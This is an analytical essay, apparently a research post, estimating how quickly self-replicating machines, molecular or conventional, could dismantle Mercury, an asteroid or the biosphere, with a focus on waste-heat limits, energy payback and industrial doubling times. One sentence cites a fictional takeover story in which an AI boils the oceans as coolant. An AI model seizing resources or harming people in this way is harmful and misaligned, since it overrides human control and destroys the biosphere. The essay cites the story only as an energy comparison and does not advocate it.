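In a vacuum, a surface can lose heat only by radiating it or by shedding hot material. If radiation has to do the whole job, the surface temperature is at least:

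> *T* = (*H* ÷ *σA*)^¼
>
> where *H* is the waste heat in watts, *A* is the surface area and *σ* is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power

If Mercury were converted in one week and only a tenth of the energy became heat at the surface, the surface would have to radiate at about 21,000 K, more than three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. The table shows how long the conversion would take at lower surface temperatures.

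| Highest surface temperature | 10% of the energy becomes heat | 1% becomes heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 3,800 years | 380 years |
| 2,000 K (rock melts) | 240 years | 24 years |
| 3,000 K (iron and rock boil) | 47 years | 5 years |
| 4,000 K (the most heat-resistant materials melt) | 15 years | 18 months |

These times treat Mercury's surface as constant. It would shrink as the machines removed the planet, so the real times would be somewhat longer.

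Heat also affects Armstrong and Sandberg's slower, 31-year schedule. Towards the end, their machines would use nearly 10^24 watts. If a tenth of that became heat on Mercury, the surface would be well over 10,000 K. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* assumes that launching produces as much heat as useful work, and finds that the machines would reach their temperature limit about two decades into the project. Their power use couldn't increase after that, and the job would take decades to millennia longer than scheduled. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core, but their model contains no limit on heat.

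More efficient machines would not reduce the heat nearly enough. To finish in a week with the surface at 1,000 K, they could waste only about one part in two million of the energy. Launching unrefined rock and processing it in orbit would move most of the work off the planet, but the surface would still reach about 16,000 K because its temperature varies only with the fourth root of the heat.

The planet can't absorb the heat either. The waste heat from the one-week conversion would warm Mercury by about 3,000 K even if it spread evenly through the whole planet, which it wouldn't, because heat travels only about a metre through solid rock in a week.

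Bradbury's *Planetary Dismantlement* proposes enlarging the radiating surface by growing tall diamondoid stalks topped with radiator panels. Radiators at 1,000 K would have to cover a sphere about 1.1 million kilometres in radius, nearly three times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Packing the panels into a smaller sphere wouldn't help, because they would mostly radiate onto one another. Thin panels of that area would have only a tiny fraction of Mercury's mass, but nobody has designed a system that could carry so much heat over a million kilometres.

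Another possibility is to let the planet boil. If Mercury received the Sun's entire output, its iron atoms would average about 6,000 metres a second, fast enough to escape the planet's gravity. Leitl agreed that vaporising the planet was easy but saw no way to recover all the material. Bradbury proposed layers of cool mesh at increasing distances, each collecting particular elements as the vapour condensed. But boiling puts nearly all the energy into heat, and the mesh would have to radiate much of it away to solidify the vapour, so it would have to be at least as large as the radiators it replaced.

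*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests throwing rock a few hundred metres up and catching it with massive metal satellites as they pass. The collision would heat the satellite, which could cool down elsewhere. This is more promising because the heat is carried away with the rock. The post does not specify how large the satellites would have to be or how often they could make the trip.

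### When faster copying stops helping

Once heat limits the power that the machines can use, adding more machines doesn't speed up the conversion. Freitas calculated this limit for replicators feeding on living things at the Earth's surface. He assumed that building a kilogram of machine released about 100 MJ of heat, and worked out how quickly the replicators could complete their last doubling without raising the global temperature above a chosen level.

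In one example, the replicators could copy themselves in 100 seconds but had to keep the Earth's average temperature at or below 300 K. They would reach that limit after converting only 0.001% of the biosphere. Converting the rest would take about 17 more doublings, or 28 minutes at full speed. But because the total power couldn't grow, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before, and all 17 would take about seven months.

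The result depends heavily on efficiency. At the boiling point of water, Freitas's method implies that the final doubling takes about twelve days if building releases 100 MJ/kg, and about 17 minutes if it releases 0.1 MJ/kg. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg was possible in principle, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

Heat would also limit how fast machines could convert Mercury. If the surface were at 1,000 K and a tenth of the energy became heat, they could process about 9 × 10^19 kilograms a year, or 1/3,800 of the planet's mass. Replicators that doubled every hour would reach that rate sooner than those that doubled every month, but they would process material no faster after that.

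Dismantling the Earth would be harder still. One commenter on *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* estimated that doing so in less than a thousand years would produce at least megawatts of heat per square metre, with temperatures of a few thousand kelvin. The essay's author agreed that waste heat is the biggest problem, even for dismantling Mercury over centuries. In the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It*, the AI boils the oceans as coolant. Boiling them would absorb about 4 × 10^27 joules, less than a fifty-thousandth of the energy needed to pull the Earth apart against its own gravity.

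### A one-kilometre asteroid

An asteroid 1 km across with twice the density of water weighs about 10^12 kilograms. Anything moving faster than about half a metre a second escapes its gravity, so lifting the material takes almost no energy. Breaking all the rock down would take about 10^19 joules.

At 2.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the asteroid receives less than 150 megawatts of sunlight, so converting it with that power alone would take more than two thousand years. Converting it in a week would require about 1.7 × 10^13 watts, nearly as much as humanity uses. To supply that, perfect solar collectors would have to cover about 93,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Hungary. If they were made of film with a mass of 10 grams per square metre, their total mass would be 930,000 tonnes, a little under a thousandth of the asteroid's.

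Real collectors would be heavier and less efficient. At 100 grams per square metre and 50% efficiency, their mass would be nearly 2% of the asteroid's, which is still a small share. Turning the elements into finished machinery would take more energy. At 100 MJ/kg, the site would need ten times the collecting area, and the heavier collectors would use up almost a fifth of the asteroid.

The heat is manageable too, but the asteroid would need radiators to shed it. If a tenth of the energy needed to break down the rock became heat, the bare asteroid would reach about 1,770 K, close to the melting point of rock. About 600 square kilometres of radiator panels at 400 K could remove that heat. Even if all the energy became heat, 6,000 square kilometres would be enough, which is a small addition to the collectors. A pumped coolant would have to carry the heat tens of kilometres, compared with a million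 kilometres at Mercury.

A larger body takes longer to shed the heat from conversion, because a body ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass but only a hundred times the surface area. The table is based on the assumptions that a tenth of the energy becomes heat, the surface stays at 1,000 K and no radiators are added.

| Body | Diameter | Shortest conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Small asteroid | 1 km | 10 weeks |
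| Medium asteroid | 10 km | 2 years |
| Large asteroid | 100 km | 19 years |
| Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt | 940 km | 190 years |
| Mercury | 4,880 km | 3,800 years |

A forecast for "an asteroid" can therefore be physically reasonable for one asteroid and completely unrealistic for another. Extra radiators would shorten all these times, but they are much easier to build around a small body than a large one.

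All of this assumes that the collectors are in place when the week begins. Building them from a small seed takes longer, and the minimum time depends on how long a collector takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* calls this the energy payback time. A panel that takes 100 MJ to build and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

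The 10-gram film would do much better. If it took 500 MJ/kg to make and was 50% efficient, it would generate as much energy as its manufacture used in about 15 hours at the asteroid. Growing from 1 kg of film to enough for the whole job would take nearly three weeks, or about four days if the film took only 100 MJ/kg to make. Both growth times leave out the mines, refineries and factories, so any complete industry would take longer.

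### A swarm without a planet

A Dyson swarm may need very little of Mercury, the planet people usually propose taking apart to build one. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated 4 kilograms per square metre by dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area they wanted to cover. They noted that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with supporting struts, was more likely.

Sandberg's blog, *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, reports Drexler's suggestion that the sheets making up a shell around the Sun could weigh about 0.78 grams per square metre. At that weight, the pressure of sunlight on a sheet balances the Sun's gravity, so the sheet stays in place without orbiting. A complete shell at the Earth's distance would have a mass of about 2.2 × 10^20 kilograms, which is less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass and about 9% of the asteroid belt's.

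Taking only that much from Mercury would also leave far less heat to remove. With the surface at 1,000 K and a tenth of the energy becoming heat, the machines could dig up, refine and launch the material in about three years, compared with 3,800 years for the whole planet. Spreading the work over many asteroids would be faster still, since each could have its own radiators. The sheets would also need equipment to convert and transmit the energy, which would add weight. Even so, a superintelligence that wanted the Sun's energy would have little reason to dismantle a whole planet first.

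### Getting the seed there

At 100 kilometres a second, about six times the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, travelling the distance from the Earth to the Sun takes 17 days. An asteroid orbiting at 2.7 times that distance from the Sun comes no closer to the Earth than about 1.7 times that distance, so the trip would take about 29 days at the closest approach and about nine weeks if the asteroid were on the far side of the Sun. A trip to Mercury at its closest would take around ten days.

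A fixed launcher near the Earth could provide the seed's initial speed, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose for their much longer journeys, but the spacecraft has to carry whatever it uses to stop. With an engine whose exhaust leaves at 30 kilometres a second, typical of a good ion drive, stopping from 100 kilometres a second takes 27 kilograms of propellant for every kilogram that arrives. That is a small amount for a 1 kg seed, but for a thousand-tonne seed with its own mine and refinery, the launcher would have to accelerate 28,000 tonnes.

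Going faster soon becomes impractical. To reach the same asteroid in three days, the seed would have to travel at nearly 1,000 kilometres a second. Stopping with the same engine would take more than a hundred trillion kilograms of propellant per kilogram of seed.

A near-Earth asteroid would be a much better target for a fast conversion. If it passed Earth within a tenth of the Earth–Sun distance, a seed travelling at 100 kilometres a second could reach it in under two days. It would also receive about seven times as much sunlight as one in the asteroid belt, so the collectors for a one-week conversion would cover about 13,000 square kilometres instead of 93,000.

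## How much of the spread in estimates nanotechnology explains

Published estimates of how long it would take to dismantle Mercury or build a Dyson swarm range from eleven days to many millennia. Both the shortest and longest estimates are based on working molecular machines. Armstrong and Sandberg got 31 years with a plan that doesn't need such machines. Nanotechnology therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. To work out how much it does explain, we would need to estimate how fast an automated industry could grow without nanotechnology.

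The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a physicist at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He published his calculations in a series of online posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), and summarised several of the results in an essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

### The estimates side by side

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Quantity measured | Doubling time | Assumes molecular nanotechnology? |
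|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | One replicator with unlimited supplies | Its descendants outweigh the Earth | Growth time: under 2 days | 1,000 seconds | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | AI solves protein folding | First molecular nanotechnology | Development time: about a week | None given | Yes |
| Cotra | A vast population of superhuman AI agents | Technologies such as molecular nanotechnology | Development time: 1–2 years | None given | Yes |
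| Yudkowsky and Soares | One micron-sized replicator | Biosphere consumed | Shortest conversion time: 3 hours to 30 days | 1 hour | Yes |
| Bradbury | Machines start work on Mercury | Mercury dismantled | Conversion time: 11 days | Under 3.5 hours from a 1 kg seed | Yes |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 1 km² of solar panels on Mercury | Mercury dismantled | Conversion time: 31 years | About 8 months | No |
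| *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* | Working nanoassemblers | Dyson swarm | Construction time: centuries to millennia | None given | Yes |
| Forethought, first robots | Robots can do all physical work | Robot population doubles | Doubling time | About a year in the main text, a few years in an appendix | No |
| Forethought, upper limit on speed | Mature technology | Robot population doubles | Doubling time | Days or weeks | Not specified |
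| Binder, current methods | Automated economy already organised for growth | Output doubles | Doubling time | 9–14 months | No |
| Binder, starting from today's economy | Full automation | Energy output doubles | Time to first doubling: about 4 years | About half that for the second doubling | No |
| Binder, best existing or past methods | Automated economy already organised for growth | Output doubles | Doubling time | 4–8 months | No |
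| Binder, minimal solar grid | Robots and factories available | Power supply doubles | Doubling time | 10 days to a month | No |

Only the rows for Bradbury and for Armstrong and Sandberg include a time for dismantling a planet, and the two times differ by a factor of about 1,000. Bradbury assumes nanotechnology and Armstrong and Sandberg don't, but that may not account for all of the difference.

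But *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* also assumes working nanoassemblers, and still estimates that a Dyson swarm would take at least several centuries. Even 300 years is about 10,000 times as long as Bradbury's eleven days. The two authors disagree about energy, heat and materials, and assuming that molecular machines work does not resolve those disagreements.

### An economy that copies itself

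Binder's main data are the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion records show how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. Forecasts based on such tables can be good. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

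Suppose robots and computers do all the work, and the economy puts everything it makes into growing. Its output then has three uses:

> output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment needed
>
> where *g* is the growth rate per year

Binder solves this for all the industries together to find the highest growth rate, *g*, that they can sustain. For example, in a one-industry economy, if inputs and replacements take half the output and each dollar of yearly output requires 72 cents' worth of equipment, then *g* is 0.5 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.69. With continuous reinvestment, that economy doubles in a year.

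If labour is free and factories run as they do now, the doubling time calculated from US data is 1.1 years. Binder then adds the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. He also lets the factories run longer hours. With these changes, the doubling time is about 1.2 years if factories still stop for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilisation, and nine months if they never stop.

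The cost of robots hardly affects how fast the economy could double, because a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Consumption and energy matter more. Binder finds that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and that one replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years.

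One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, though he hadn't investigated the problem in detail. He also assumes that someone has already done the research needed to create the AI and robot workers.

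Forethought also estimates about a year, but its estimate isn't fully independent support, because Binder and a colleague suggested one of its two methods. The other method starts with a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories quickly adds costs that raise the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheaper AI labour then lowers it to about a year or less.

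Today's economy couldn't start growing at these rates immediately. Machinery is about 1% of US output, and it would have to make up about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the second part of the series, he finds that the first doubling of energy output would take about four years after full automation if construction takes half a year and half of output is reinvested. The second doubling would take just over two years.

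Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show fast growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of them as forecasts, but it matters less here because the comparison requires only a plausible speed for industry without molecular machines.

### Faster growth with ordinary machines

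In the third part, Binder lets the economy change its methods, but only to ones that people use now or have used in the past. The economy no longer needs offices or vehicle cabs for human workers. It can also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because at one doubling a year it would grow a billionfold during the life of a thirty-year machine. Some old methods become attractive again when robots are cheap. For example, a steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne. Together, these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

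Construction delays make further gains harder. Binder illustrates this with a simple economy in which new equipment starts working only after a delay:

> *g* = *r* × e^(−*g* × delay)
>
> where *r* is the growth rate the economy would have with no delay

If *r* is 1 per year and the delay is six months, the economy doubles in about a year. Making the equipment ten times as productive shortens the doubling time to about three months, compared with 25 days if there were no delay. The very fast arms of a molecular factory would likewise be of limited use if each new mine and refinery took months to build.

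One of Binder's readers had made a cruder estimate for a machine shop that copies itself and got a doubling time of about five weeks. Most of the gain came from making everything five times smaller. The reader stopped at five because ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way as other machines when they shrink. The estimate is rough, but it shows that machines can get part of the advantage of being small while still being far larger than molecules.

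### A solar grid that doubles in weeks

Binder's fastest system is a solar power grid for the Earth, designed to reproduce quickly rather than to last. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. The light-absorbing layers are perovskite, a type of crystal that works well even when only half a micron thick. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre and only has to last a year.

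Making that square metre takes about 4 MJ, and it delivers about 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day. Batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raise that to about ten days, compared with about a year for present-day solar power. Including the energy and time needed to build smelters and factories, the grid would double in about 16 days. Other versions of the design double in ten days to a month, even with twelve days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain.

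Binder assumes no molecular nanotechnology, but he allows for decades of engineering improvements. Nobody has deployed the perovskite cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours instead of a year. Vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains than a power grid, and Binder thinks they could hold the rest of the economy back. He therefore shows that ordinary technology might double a power supply in weeks, but not that it could double a whole industry that quickly.

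Nanotechnology could speed up this grid only to a limited extent, because a molecular battery still stores energy in chemical bonds and a molecular power line still has resistance. Binder thinks a nanotechnological economy that needed to store and transmit power would also take weeks to double. He can't rule out that one that did everything locally would double in several days, perhaps three to five times as fast as the ordinary grid.

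Collectors in space would need no batteries for the night and no protection from rain. But the film is about two thirds plastic by weight, so an asteroid site would need a supply of carbon. Binder's batteries also need air. His 16 days are therefore only a rough guide to what ordinary equipment might achieve on an asteroid.

### Changing only the doubling time

The simplest way to measure the effect of nanotechnology is to hold everything else constant and shorten the doubling time. The table starts from a 1 kg seed and leaves out development, travel and physical limits. The last column gives the improvement over a doubling time of one year.

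| Doubling time | Mercury (78 doublings) | 1 km asteroid (40 doublings) | Improvement in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78 years | 40 years | 0 |
| 16 days | 3.4 years | 21 months | 1.4 |
| 1 week | 18 months | 9 months | 1.7 |
| 1 day | 11 weeks | 40 days | 2.6 |
| 1 hour | 3 days | 40 hours | 3.9 |

The improvement is the same for Mercury and the asteroid, because each doubling shortens by the same factor however many there are.

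How much of the spread nanotechnology explains depends on how fast ordinary machines can double. If they can double only once a year, and molecular machines can double every hour, nanotechnology explains all 3.9 orders of magnitude. If a complete ordinary industry could double as fast as Binder's solar grid, better conventional design would explain 1.4 orders of magnitude and nanotechnology about 2.6.

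### Adding development, travel and heat

Most of that improvement disappears once the total includes other delays. The next table compares yearly doubling with hourly doubling and adds one delay at a time. It allows two years for development, the upper end of Cotra's forecast. The seed travels at 100 kilometres a second, reaching Mercury in ten days and the asteroid in 29 days when they are closest. For heat, the table assumes that the surface stays at 1,000 K, a tenth of the energy becomes heat, and nobody adds radiators.

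| Total includes | Mercury, yearly → hourly doubling | Improvement | 1 km asteroid, yearly → hourly doubling | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 78 years → 3 days | 3.9 | 40 years → 40 hours | 3.9 |
| Plus development | 80 years → 2.0 years | 1.6 | 42 years → 2.0 years | 1.3 |
| Plus travel | 80 years → 2.0 years | 1.6 | 42 years → 2.1 years | 1.3 |
| Plus heat | 3,870 years → 3,800 years | 0.01 | 42 years → 2.3 years | 1.3 |

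Including two years of development cuts the speedup from roughly 9,000-fold to 40-fold for Mercury and 21-fold for the asteroid. If machines double every hour, development takes up more than 99% of the total time. With weekly doubling, converting Mercury would take three and a half years, including development, and hourly doubling would save only a year and a half of that.

Ordinary machines might even finish before molecular ones. A complete ordinary industry that doubled every 16 days and needed no further invention would convert the asteroid in 21 months, before the molecular machines had started. Converting Mercury would take 3.4 years, ignoring heat, so nanotechnology would have to arrive within about that time to be any faster. This comparison favours ordinary machines because it leaves out some development that Binder's grid would need.

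Travel time makes little difference in the table because the two years of development make up most of the total time in the fast case. If development took no time, adding the ten-day trip to Mercury would cut the improvement from 3.9 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

Heat limits the work far more at Mercury than at the asteroid. The bare asteroid can shed its heat in ten weeks, which adds little to a two-year project. Solar collectors at the asteroid's distance from the Sun couldn't double every hour, but growing enough of them would add less than a month. At Mercury, waiting for the surface to cool takes up nearly all the time with either kind of machine, so hourly doubling makes the whole job less than 2% faster.

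Machines that could tolerate more heat would benefit more from fast copying. Suppose the surface could reach 2,000 K and only 1% of the energy became heat. The job would then take about 99 years if the machines doubled in number every year and 26 years if they doubled every hour, an improvement of 0.6 orders of magnitude. At 4,000 K, where even the most heat-resistant materials melt, the improvement would be about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

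Nanotechnology would also help more with a less ambitious project. If the machines dug up only enough of Mercury to build a Dyson swarm from Drexler's lightweight solar sheets, they would have far less heat to shed. The project would then take about 70 years with a doubling time of one year, and about five years with a doubling time of one hour. By contrast, nanotechnology would barely shorten the time needed to use up the entire planet.

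### Why the order of changes matters

Suppose one forecaster allows two years for development, assumes yearly doubling, and accounts for heat. Another allows one week for development, as Yudkowsky guessed, assumes hourly doubling, and ignores heat. Both include the same travel time. The first forecast for converting Mercury is 3,870 years and the second is 20 days, a difference of 4.8 orders of magnitude.

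Changing only the doubling time in the slow forecast lowers the total to 3,800 years, which is less than 1% of the difference between the forecasts on a logarithmic scale. But shortening development and ignoring heat first lowers the total to 78 years. Switching to hourly doubling then lowers it to 20 days, a drop of 3.1 orders of magnitude, or 65% of the difference.

Both calculations are correct, because the delays add up and shortening one changes the total very little while another is much longer. Fast copying therefore makes much more difference once heat and development are no longer holding the project back. People who assume a superintelligence would solve everything else quickly will see nanotechnology as decisive, while those who expect centuries of cooling will see it as a minor factor.

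The table gives the range over all possible orders. In the right-hand column, nanotechnology accounts for only the improvement from 16 days to one hour.

| Share of the difference due to nanotechnology | If ordinary industry doubles once a year | If ordinary industry doubles every 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Under 1% to 65% | Under 1% to 37% |
| 1 km asteroid | 49% to 99% | 9% to 48% |

Averaging over the six possible orders in the left-hand column would give 27% for Mercury and 71% for the asteroid. These averages look more precise than they are, because they depend on the two forecasts chosen and don't show how much the answer changes with the other assumptions.

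The shares also count only the effect of faster copying. Molecular machines might waste less energy as well, and on Mercury that could matter more than their speed. If they turned 1% of the energy into heat instead of 10%, the lowest share for nanotechnology there would rise from under 1% to about 21%.
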